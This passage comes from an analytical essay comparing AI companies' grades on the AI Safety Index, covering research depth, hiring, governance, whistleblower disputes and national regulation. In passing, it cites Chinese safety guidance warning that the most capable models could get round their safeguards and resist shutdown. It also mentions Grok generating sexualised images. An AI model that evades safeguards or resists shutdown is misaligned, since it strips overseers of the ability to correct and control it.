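The four established labs published 123 of the 127 papers. On this measure the default grouping looks about right, except that Meta is much closer to Alibaba than to OpenAI. A grouping based on published safety research could reasonably put Meta with the newer companies.

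A company with a zero in the table may still do safety research. The Institute credits Z.ai with some research that the company builds into its products, and this work may never become a paper. Stein-Perlman's original collection left out the five newer entrants, so the Institute's staff searched for those companies' papers separately and could have missed some, particularly in Chinese.

Raw counts also favour companies that publish more, so it is useful to compare the share of each company's research that concerns safety. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, estimated this share by having an AI model sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling clearly at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its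 work around 2023.

That conclusion is too strong. A commenter pointed out that Finke had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where much of its safety work appears, and Finke agreed to add it. Another objected that the labs rarely publish the research that improves their main models. DeepMind also publishes a lot of ordinary science, which makes its safety share look small. On the Institute's list, Anthropic's safety papers rose from 11 in 2024 to 20 in 2025, but their share of its research could still have fallen. Anthropic appears to publish much more research of every kind now, and outsiders don't know how its researchers divide their time.

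### Hiring, departures and founders

Job advertisements are more current than papers, but they track openings rather than research. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* has a daily archive of postings for only Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI found that over one year, the share of openings in sales and related work rose from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. This doesn't mean that either company cut its safety teams. One advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, and a company can keep its researchers while hiring more salespeople.

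Other counts have the same weakness. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reported fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI in 2025 than the year before and more at Google DeepMind. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic in July for people to prevent misuse of its models for explosives, nuclear weapons, fraud and the like. Some of those jobs were for enforcement analysts. They may prevent a lot of harm, but reviewing suspicious accounts is different work from testing whether a model is deceiving its overseers, and a company could have many analysts doing the first and few researchers doing the second.

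A similar problem arises at xAI, where the "human data" team includes hundreds of experts who train Grok in subjects from finance to science. Counting them as AI researchers would make xAI's research staff look very deep. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported in June that an engineer from SpaceX's satellite business was taking over this team from a college-aged engineer who had been at xAI for a year and a half. Neither choice suggests that xAI had many senior AI researchers available to lead the team, though this is evidence from only one position.

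The most visible evidence on retention is the departure of well-known people. Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, and Anthropic also attracted the former Google researchers Niki Parmar and Neil Houlsby, according to Fortune (2025). These moves increased Anthropic's research depth and slightly reduced its rivals', but the depth of the established group as a whole stayed about the same. Google DeepMind reportedly bars some researchers from joining competitors for six to twelve months. Such a clause could improve a company's retention figures even if its researchers are no happier working there.

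Researchers have left Anthropic too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, quit in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned in September, in a post with 159 million views, after three years of research on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two prominent resignations aren't much evidence of the rate at which safety staff leave. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many safety researchers each company had at the start of a year and how many of them were still there at the end. Epoch AI notes that even total staff numbers for Anthropic and OpenAI aren't recent.

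The founders' careers are well documented but are a poor guide to a company's score. Anthropic and Mistral both had founders who had done serious research at established labs, but in July Anthropic had the highest score of the nine companies and Mistral had the lowest.

### Recalculating the gap

Too many figures are missing to measure each company's research depth reliably and plot it against the safety scores. It is still possible to regroup the companies and see how the averages change.

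Under the default grouping, the established labs' July scores average 2.07 (total 8.27) and the newer entrants' average 0.64 (total 3.20), a gap of 1.43 points.

We can judge how surprising that is by writing each score on a card, shuffling the nine cards and dealing four into one pile and five into another. If the labels "established" and "newer" had nothing to do with safety, the real grouping would be like one of these random deals. There are 126 possible deals (9 × 8 × 7 × 6 ordered draws of four cards, divided by the 24 orders in which each set can appear). Only one puts the four highest scores in the smaller pile, and it matches the default grouping. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap this large in that direction once in 126 deals, or 0.8 percent of the time.

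This makes luck a poor explanation, but it doesn't show that research depth is the cause. The pattern would be exactly the same if the real cause were country or money. The nine companies also aren't independent cases, since three of them work under the same Chinese regulations and one panel graded them all.

Grouping the companies by founding date gives a very different result. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all date from before 2020, and their scores total 7.36, an average of 1.47. Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral came later, and their scores total 4.11, an average of 1.03. The older companies are still ahead, but 27 of the 126 possible ways to split the nine companies into groups of five and four would give the group of five at least as large a lead. Chance alone would therefore produce such a gap more than one time in five, so it is weak evidence of a real difference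 between older and newer companies.

Removing Anthropic, which has the highest score, changes this completely, and age then predicts the scores very well. The remaining later companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, have a total of 1.45 and an average of 0.48, while the older five still average 1.47. Eight companies can be divided into groups of five and three in 56 ways, and no other division gives the group of five as large a lead.

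| Grouping | Average of the deeper or older group | Average of the rest | Gap | Splits at least as extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.07 | 0.64 | 1.43 | 1 of 126 |
| Default, without Anthropic | 1.87 | 0.64 | 1.23 | 1 of 56 |
| Default, but with Meta among the newer entrants | 2.32 | 0.75 | 1.56 | 1 of 84 |
| Default, but with Mistral among the established labs | 1.72 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 6 of 126 |
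| At least one safety paper since 2023 | 1.83 | 0.58 | 1.25 | 2 of 126 |
| Founded before 2020 | 1.47 | 1.03 | 0.44 | 27 of 126 |
| Founded before 2020, without Anthropic | 1.47 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 1 of 56 |

The default result doesn't depend on Anthropic, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta still average 1.87 without it. The result also holds if Meta or Mistral is moved to the other group. But the case for grouping companies by research depth rather than age rests almost entirely on Anthropic. It's the only young company among the established labs, and it scores far above the other three companies founded since 2020. Because Anthropic differs from those three in its mission and funding as well as its researchers, it can't reasonably support that much of the argument alone.

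Age might even matter a little among the newer entrants. The two older ones, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, score 0.88 and 0.87, while the three founded in 2023 average 0.48. But the comparison covers only five companies, and both of the older ones are Chinese.

Grouping the companies by safety papers involves some double counting, because the list of papers is also one of the index's 37 indicators. If every indicator in its domain counted equally, going from an F to an A on that indicator would raise a company's overall score by about 0.17, which is too little to explain a gap of 1.25. The double counting is still one reason to prefer a measure of research depth from outside the index, if the companies supply one.

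### Choosing the groups after seeing the scores

The figure of 1 in 126 is valid only if whoever chose the groups did so without looking at the cards. Anyone who has seen the July ranking can draw a line below fourth place, find something the top four have in common and report a 1-in-126 result. This would work for any ranking, even one unrelated to safety.

The default grouping is better justified than that, but it still involved choices, and earlier grades were already public. Anthropic could go in either group because of its age, Meta because it publishes little safety research, Mistral because of its founders, and Z.ai because it began at a university in 2019. Four choices with two options each make 16 possible groupings. Someone who tries all 16 and reports the most striking result has had 16 chances to find it, so the usual calculation overstates its strength.

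As a check, the default grouping can be applied to the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, from December 2025, in which the established labs averaged 2.04 and the index's four newer entrants averaged 1.07. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight companies as the first group, and in three of them (about 4 percent) that group leads by at least this much. One is the default grouping, and the other two replace Meta with xAI or Z.ai, which both scored slightly higher than Meta in that edition. The established labs' advantage still looks real, but July's perfect separation is new and depends on Meta having overtaken xAI and Z.ai since December.

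Those two editions share most of their companies, reviewers and indicators, so this is a limited check. A better check would be to record the groups now, with reasons, and test them against the next edition.

### Changes within companies

Another approach is to follow one company as its research staff changes. Its country and founding date stay the same, so they can't explain changes in its safety practices. If research depth matters, those practices should get worse after experienced staff leave and improve after experienced staff join, with some delay.

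OpenAI ought to be the best case, because its Superalignment team dissolved in 2024, when both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Leike, left the company. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute was still telling OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". But the first index appeared after the team had gone, so there is no earlier score to compare. OpenAI's grade rose from D+ in that first edition to C in July 2025 and C+ in December, then fell back to C in July 2026 with a drop of only 0.03 points. Either losing the team had already lowered the grade by the first edition, or the rest of the company made up for its absence.

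OpenAI's publications don't settle the matter either. It published two safety papers in 2023, twelve in 2024 and nine in 2025, so its output didn't collapse. Papers often appear months after the work is done, though, and people who had already left may have written some of the twelve. About a year after the departures, OpenAI added the clause about competitors to its framework and released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. That timing fits the idea that the company had lost people who would have objected. But Google was late with a model card the same spring, so competition, which affected both companies, is at least as good an explanation.

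Meta is the opposite case, because it hired many AI researchers from its rivals in the middle of 2025. Its score rose from only 1.10 that December to 1.32 by July 2026. The other three established labs fell by an average of 0.04 over the same period, so Meta gained about 0.26 relative to them. It also published three safety papers in the first five months of 2026, up from one in 2025. The hiring could plausibly take a year to affect the score, since new staff need time to run tests and write policies.

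The hiring probably didn't cause much of this. Meta was hiring mainly to build better models, and its largest improvement was in information sharing, which doesn't take a large team of scientists. Its new framework, from April 2026, covers more risks but makes a weaker promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, it added loss of control to the risks that Meta considers. But it also allows Meta to "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical threshold, where the old version required the company to stop.

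The timing of staff departures matches the fall in score most closely at xAI. Fortune (2026) reported that half of xAI's founding team had left by February 2026, and that two cofounders and at least six other researchers had left within a few weeks. One of those cofounders, Jimmy Ba, led research and safety. Between December and July, xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65.

The other three newer entrants in both editions also fell, by an average of 0.30 points. xAI fell by 0.52 points, so only 0.22 points of its fall are specific to xAI, which is less than the difference between DeepSeek's fall and Alibaba's. DeepSeek fell slightly further than xAI, which is a reason not to explain any one company's grade by its latest staff news.

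The order of events also fits the theory poorly. Grok was already producing sexualised images in large numbers at the end of December, weeks before Ba left. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports a claim by Devin Kim, a former engineer, that xAI fired him in September 2025 after he complained about safety. If he's right, the company was neglecting safety while it still had most of its senior researchers. The researchers may have left partly because xAI was in trouble or because SpaceX was buying it, and in either case their departure would be more a symptom of the company's situation than a cause of it.

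So the timing fits reasonably well at xAI and loosely at Meta, but it can't be tested properly at OpenAI. This supports research depth less strongly than the comparison between the groups does, and much stronger evidence was unlikely from only three companies that each changed in many ways at once. A stronger test would need the number of safety researchers at each company every year, and their access to computing power and unreleased models.

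### The companies nobody has rated

Young companies with very experienced researchers and few customers would best help separate the effect of research depth from the effects of age and wealth, but the index leaves them out. Sutskever founded one, Safe Superintelligence, after leaving OpenAI. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded another, Thinking Machines.

TrueUp's *AI Report* (2026) includes both in its November list of the 50 "hottest" AI companies, along with Reflection AI and AMI Labs. Reflection's founders came from DeepMind. AMI Labs has hired former researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI, according to FutureSearch.

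The Future of Life Institute doesn't rate any of the four because it mainly selects companies that have released some of the most capable models. That's sensible for an index of current risks, but it means a company that showed caution by not releasing a model would never qualify for a grade. Until a company releases something, outsiders also have no system card to read and no model to test.

For now, these companies are known more by reputation than by their records. Finke describes a ranking, common among acquaintances, that puts Thinking Machines level with OpenAI and Google DeepMind and ahead of Meta, Mistral and xAI. It puts Z.ai and Alibaba below Mistral and xAI, the reverse of their order in the July index. Filling in the missing grades from reputation or the founders' careers would be unwise, given how far apart Anthropic and Mistral ended up.

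Each company's row should therefore start as "unknown". Useful evidence would be a published safety framework, a named head of safety, the number of full-time safety staff and any agreement with outside testers. If Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines have most of these while they are still small, the case for research depth will depend less heavily on Anthropic. If they look more like Mistral, experienced researchers are probably not enough to produce these practices.

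## Accounting for mission, funding and control

Regrouping the companies left research depth as a plausible explanation for the gap in grades, but the case for it depended heavily on Anthropic. Anthropic also has an unusual mission, a lot of money and an unusual system of control, and any of these could be the reason for its high grade. One way to test these explanations is to pair companies that are alike in most respects and see whether their safety grades still differ.

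### Three matched pairs

Anthropic and OpenAI are the closest match. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, all seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei had written most of OpenAI's charter, which commits it to developing powerful AI safely. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts that the founders left because they doubted OpenAI was on course to do that. Both companies are American, keep their main models closed and compete at the frontier. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against investors' interests.

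Country, open release and distance from the frontier therefore can't explain why Anthropic scored 2.66 in July and OpenAI 2.28. The founders' purpose might explain it, but the difference is only 0.38 points, about a quarter of the gap between the established labs and the newer entrants. That explanation is also partly circular, because the Future of Life Institute counts a company's structure and mandate among its four governance indicators. The two companies differ most on governance, where Anthropic got a B and OpenAI a C, and this accounts for about 0.17 points of the difference.

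Comparing this pair can't separate the effect of mission from that of research depth either. The people who left OpenAI over its direction and founded Anthropic were experienced researchers, and Jan Leike later left OpenAI to join them. If a company's mission attracts safety researchers, a stronger mission will bring greater research depth, and mission may affect safety practices mainly by bringing in those researchers.

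Google DeepMind and Meta both have large, long-established research groups and the backing of a rich, ordinary for-profit company, but Google DeepMind scored 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Wealth and a deep research staff evidently don't guarantee a grade like Google DeepMind's, and a company doesn't need a special legal structure to earn one. The two differ much more in safety research, where Google DeepMind has 40 papers since 2023 and Meta has nine. This fits the theory that depth in safety matters more than depth in AI generally. But DeepMind's founders were publicly worried about advanced AI before Google bought the company in 2014, so their views could explain both the papers and the grade.

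The third pair, xAI and Anthropic, is the most informative. Both are young, well-funded American companies that experienced researchers helped start. Their stated missions were also similar. Musk said xAI, which he established in 2023, would be a safer alternative to OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Yet xAI scored 0.65, two points below Anthropic.

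A founder's stated purpose is therefore a poor guide to a company's safety, and the company's legal form can be just as misleading. xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, with a duty to have a positive effect on society, and quietly gave up that status in May 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, it was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later.

Lack of money can't explain xAI's grade either. A hundred safety researchers at, say, $1 million a year each would cost $100 million a year, and xAI's owner, SpaceX, raised $75 billion when it listed its shares in June. Comparing the pair doesn't rule out differences in how much the leaders care about safety in practice, how many people they employ to work on it, or who can overrule them. Commercial pressure could also explain the grade, since xAI was trying to catch up with more popular products.

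### Who can stop a release

Frameworks describe who normally approves a model, but a company's owners can change the framework or replace the people who apply it. The table therefore shows who controls each company and whether anyone could block a release that management wants.

| Company | Who controls it | Who could stop a release against management's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust that elects most of the board, and the seven founders | The board |
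| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Unclear |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody identified |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | Nobody identified |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder of High-Flyer | Nobody identified |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba Group | Nobody identified |
| Z.ai | No controlling owner | Nobody identified |
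| Mistral | No controlling owner | Nobody identified |

OpenAI has the clearest arrangement on paper. Its foundation kept control when the company restructured in October 2025, and the Safety and Security Committee is part of the foundation. Under an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the committee can require safeguards and halt a release.

But OpenAI's history suggests that formal powers can be hard to enforce. In November 2023 its board fired Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity, campaigned for his return. He was back within five days, and two of the three directors who had fired him resigned, as TIME reports. If OpenAI's structure impeded a share listing, an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the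 2025 agreement.

Founder control can protect managers from investors who want more caution, as well as from those who want faster releases. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. For years it had resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise such issues at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Those shareholders couldn't outvote Zuckerberg, so the company could ignore them.

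DeepSeek is a similar case with even less outside scrutiny. High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, paid for its early work, so DeepSeek didn't start with venture capitalists demanding a quick return. That could have made it easier to delay a model, but nobody outside Liang's circle had the power to require one.

A case in which one of these bodies blocked a release that management wanted would be much better evidence for comparing the companies than the wording of a charter.

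### What Anthropic's share listing changed

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after selling a record $81.3 billion in shares. The company receives about $79.4 billion of that, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut*. The listing also changed who controls Anthropic.

Anthropic had long presented its Long-Term Benefit Trust as the main safeguard for its mission. The trustees, who include the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, have no financial stake in the company. They can elect and remove a majority of the board but can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* They would have to choose directors willing to do it.

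In the first confidential draft of the prospectus, the trust held control. Anthropic later added a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders, and gave it to a company made up of the seven founders, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) estimates that the founders own only about 10 percent of Anthropic. Their voting share has no expiry date, but it starts to lose its power once two or fewer founders or their successors remain.

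The trust still chooses four of the seven directors, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the board's nominating committee must consent to the fourth, and that the founders are expected to control the committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, will sit on it. If the committee refused and the seat stayed empty, the trust would have chosen three of six directors, which isn't a majority.

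The power to override the trust may have moved too. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust's designers meant this as a failsafe for investors, but critics saw it as a serious weakness, as *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees side with them. On that reading, the main risk of the safeguard being removed has shifted from investors to the founders.

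That might be an improvement. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, and they have pledged 80 percent of their shares to charity. But their combined stake was worth about $150 billion at the offer price, so the seven of them would keep about $30 billion. They would still lose a great deal if a long delay made the share price fall sharply, and the trust was designed for that kind of conflict. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official. Both have run large organisations, but neither is an AI safety researcher.

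Anthropic told investors that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. As an example, it said it had chosen not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. Deciding not to offer a product can prevent harms that a large safety team might only reduce, such as the sexualised images that Grok generated.

The prospectus also shows the limits of the mission. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to rivals if it fails. Anthropic would find it hard to slow down voluntarily after telling shareholders that. The index's July grades came four months before the listing, so its next edition will be the first to show whether Anthropic's practices get worse once its shares are publicly traded.

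### What happens to staff who object

Experienced researchers can restrain a company only if they can object without losing their jobs. The Future of Life Institute rated the companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, such as anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. On a scale from 0 to 10, Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. xAI averaged 1.0, Alibaba and Mistral 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai 0. The Institute gave a zero wherever it had no information, so a company with a good private policy could score as low as one with no policy. Mistral, for example, says it has a formal policy, but the Institute couldn't find it.

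Even the better policies have gaps. Anthropic scored zero on one measure for lacking a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. OpenAI got full marks on protecting employees who report breaches of its safety framework, but zero on protecting those who report AI risks to outside safety bodies.

The dispute over OpenAI's October firings also centred on contact with an outside safety organisation. The company accused all three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, of mishandling sensitive information, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, without giving details or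 putting anything in writing. Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing company secrets.

OpenAI responded on 9 October, saying it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI gave no details that outsiders could check.

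Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to brief investigators might pass on something confidential, and a company might enforce its rules more strictly against employees who had become inconvenient. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. That hasn't fully happened, since OpenAI later gave METR its limited assignment on one training run.

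Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court in June 2026 for retaliation and wrongful discharge. He claims that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who supervised Kim, ignored Musk's instructions. Kim says Ba fired him just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters, the source for Claims Journal's report. If Kim is right, Musk's sole control of xAI didn't ensure that the company followed even his own instructions on safety.

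Kim has since become president of the Center for AI Safety, and Grok did poorly on the center's CheatBench. That connection is a reason to check other testers' results, and Gray Swan's were also unfavorable to Grok.

The established labs have had other disputes. OpenAI fired an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January after she opposed a planned erotica feature, though the company gave sexual discrimination as the reason. Meta won an arbitration ruling under which a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, faces a $50,000 fine each time she disparages the company. A former DeepMind engineer claims that Google fired him for protesting against its military work for Israel, but Google denies that this was the reason. The Future of Life Institute found no such cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and no known retaliation at Anthropic since mid-2025.

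As with security incidents, the number of known disputes is a poor measure. A company might have none because nobody dares to object or because few people work on safety. The established labs have better policies, but given the known dismissals, it is unclear whether their employees can safely use them.

### Removing one explanation at a time

The July scores allow a rough check on all three explanations. If mission, funding or control caused most of the gap, the gap should shrink a lot when the comparison leaves out the companies that differ most on that factor.

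| Companies compared | Established labs | Newer entrants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 2.07 | 0.64 | 1.43 |
| Without Anthropic and OpenAI, which have a legal mission | 1.67 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| Only companies with very rich owners or investors | 2.07 | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| Without Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, which one person controls | 2.32 | 0.69 | 1.62 |

Leaving out Anthropic and OpenAI narrows the gap most, but more than two thirds of it remains. Mission may explain some of the established labs' lead, though this test can't separate it from whatever else makes those two companies unusual. Among the newer entrants, only xAI and Alibaba clearly have very rich backers, and comparing just those two with the established labs hardly changes the gap. Money may be necessary for good safety work, but it clearly isn't sufficient. The three companies controlled by one person, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek,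 have an average score of 0.81, compared with 1.51 for the other six. But removing those three widens the gap between the established labs and the newer entrants, so this kind of control can't be what produces it.

Making all these exclusions at once would be a stricter test, but it would leave only Google DeepMind (2.01) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87). Those two companies are in different countries, and Google DeepMind has published ten times as many safety papers, so comparing them could not show which of these differences mattered.

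### What the airline studies could do

Economists faced a similar question after the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978. New carriers entered the market, fares fell, and people worried that inexperienced or struggling airlines would cut corners on safety.

Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler (1989), in *New Entrants and Safety*, compared the safety records of established airlines with those of carriers that had entered since deregulation. They found no convincing evidence that the newcomers were less safe. Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 to test whether an airline's profitability in one year predicted its accident rate in the next. Lower profits were associated with more accidents, especially at the smaller carriers.

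These results are almost the reverse of the pattern among AI companies, where newcomers score much worse and wealth seems to matter less. The comparison is limited, however, because a new airline had to meet federal safety standards before it could carry passengers, and it could buy the same aircraft and hire the same experienced pilots as its rivals. New AI companies have faced no comparable entry test. The airline evidence shows that newcomers needn't be less safe, and strict minimum standards may be part of the reason.

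The bigger difference is in the data. Rose studied 35 airlines over 30 years. Not all of them operated throughout, so she had fewer than 1,050 yearly records, but still far more than the 30 overall grades in the four editions of the AI Safety Index. Investigators also counted accidents in much the same way for every airline, and dividing by the number of flights gives an accident rate. The index grades are expert opinions, mostly from the same few reviewers, about companies that decide what to disclose.

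Nine companies are also too few for the number of possible causes. A standard statistical model that included research depth, mission, money, control, country and open release would have to estimate seven numbers, one for each cause and one for the baseline. With only nine scores to estimate them from, the model could fit the data closely even if most of its explanations were wrong.

Something like Rose's test is possible for Anthropic, but with only one comparison. The company had an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, after a loss of $1.8 billion a year earlier, according to WGCU. Its safety score went from 2.67 in December to 2.66 in July. This suggests that Anthropic's grade didn't depend on its becoming profitable, but investors had been covering its losses, so it never faced the kind of pressure that a failing airline does. To repeat Rose's study properly,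 researchers would need several years of accounts from many more AI companies, and incident reports that every company had to file under the same rules.

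## Accounting for country, open release and distance from the frontier

Four of the five newer entrants (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral) are based outside the United States and release open-weight models. Their models mostly trail the best American ones. If all four score badly, the scores alone can't show whether the cause is a shallow research staff, the home country, the way they release models or their distance from the frontier.

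The overlap between country and openness has a historical cause. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, many Chinese labs began by building on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, while rushing to catch up with ChatGPT.

xAI is the only newcomer that breaks the pattern, since it is American and keeps its main models closed. It scored 0.65 in July, and the other four averaged 0.64. The established labs therefore lead xAI by 1.42 points and the whole group of newcomers by 1.43. If being foreign or open caused much of the gap, xAI should have scored well above the rest. It's only one company, and its grade had recently collapsed for reasons of its own. But even in December, before the collapse, it was only 0.13 points ahead of the three Chinese companies.

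### Which rules bind which companies

China's rules apply mainly to companies that run online services for the Chinese public. Before launching a chatbot, a company has to file its algorithm with regulators and carry out a security assessment. It also has to record where its training data came from, make the model refuse certain requests and label AI-generated content. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 percent of its turnover, according to the Future of Life Institute, and regulators can suspend its service. Since November 2025, most network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours.

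China's main technical standard for generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether a company has met the binding rules. Much of the assessment concerns content that the government considers harmful, including political speech. Passing it doesn't show that a model would refuse to help with a biological weapon.

In June, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly covered the severe risks of frontier models. A draft standard from Shanghai lists weapons, deception and self-replication as dangerous capabilities, but requires tests only for help with cyberattacks. In September the national standards committee published a third version of its non-binding AI safety guidance. According to a Bulgarian news article, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, this version was the first to warn that the most capable models could get round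 their safeguards and resist being shut down.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed voluntary safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams and test their models. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these don't include setting thresholds for severe risks. The four newcomers without a framework in June got some credit in the index for the commitments they had signed, though one reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

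The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. The developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce severe risks, and releasing the weights doesn't exempt them. They can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its safety chapter is for the most advanced models (European Union, 2025), and separate chapters cover transparency and copyright.

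In the summer of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. None of the three Chinese companies was among the first signatories. Companies that didn't sign still have to obey the Act, and according to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), adhering to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

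In the United States, the main rules come from the states. California's SB 53 applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI and xAI have both allegedly broken it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315.

| Rules | Companies they bind | Main duties | Tests for severe risks |
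|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI and labelling rules | DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, for public services in China | Filing, security assessment, labels on AI content | Not explicitly required |
| EU AI Act | Any of the nine that offers a model in the EU | Documentation for most models; risk management and incident reports for the most capable | Required for the most capable models |
| California's SB 53 | The four established labs and xAI; others if large enough | A published framework, incident reports, and a summary of risk assessments by the day of release | Summary of results required |
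| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Much the same release summary | Summary of results required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same companies | The release summary and independent audits | Summary of results required |

DeepSeek and Z.ai probably earn too little for California's full requirements to apply to them. Alibaba earns more than enough, so whether the requirements apply to it depends on how much computing power it has used for a single model.

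xAI and the established labs operate under the same American laws, so those laws can't explain the 1.42-point gap between them.

### Whether the ratings undervalue compliance

Chinese companies have a reasonable complaint that Western ratings give too much credit for promises and too little for obeying the law. The index rewards voluntary frameworks, which the established labs have changed when it suited them, whereas a Chinese company has no power to change the rules on security assessments and could lose its home market by ignoring them.

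The Future of Life Institute, which briefs its reviewers on the Chinese rules, acknowledges that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect different things. It also thinks nobody knows whether American companies are more likely to keep their own promises than Chinese companies are to follow draft standards.

But the reviewers argue that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. The Institute adds that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect their regulatory environment rather than their own safety leadership. If so, the companies already got credit for the rules and would have scored even lower without them.

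The reviewers' argument is more convincing than the complaint on severe risks. If no rule requires a company to test for help with biological weapons, it can comply with every rule without learning whether its model can provide such help. The complaint is more convincing on everyday harms, because labelling and refusal rules directly affect what users see. The grades for everyday harms are also closer, with Z.ai and Alibaba both ahead of Meta.

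Prejudice against China alone also doesn't seem to explain the scores. The three Chinese companies averaged 0.74, while the other two newcomers, xAI and Mistral, averaged 0.49. Reviewers could still have marked all three Chinese companies too low, but to explain the whole gap with the established labs, bias would have to have lowered their scores by an average of 1.33 points, more than a full letter grade. That much bias seems unlikely from a panel that had the Chinese rules available and included the head of an AI safety institute in Beijing.

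Outsiders learn little from a company's registration. By April 2025, China's registry contained 3,739 AI tools from about 2,353 firms, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that summarised a paper on the registry. Regulators often gave rejected applicants very little explanation and published approvals only in periodic lists. A buyer can check whether a model is on the list, but not how it did in the assessment or what the company had to fix.

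### Mistral under European law

Mistral's score shows that strict laws at home don't guarantee a good grade, and that low grades aren't limited to companies under Chinese law. Mistral is based in the EU, which has some of the strictest AI rules in the world, and it signed the whole Code, but it came last, with 0.33. Meta refused to sign and scored about a point higher.

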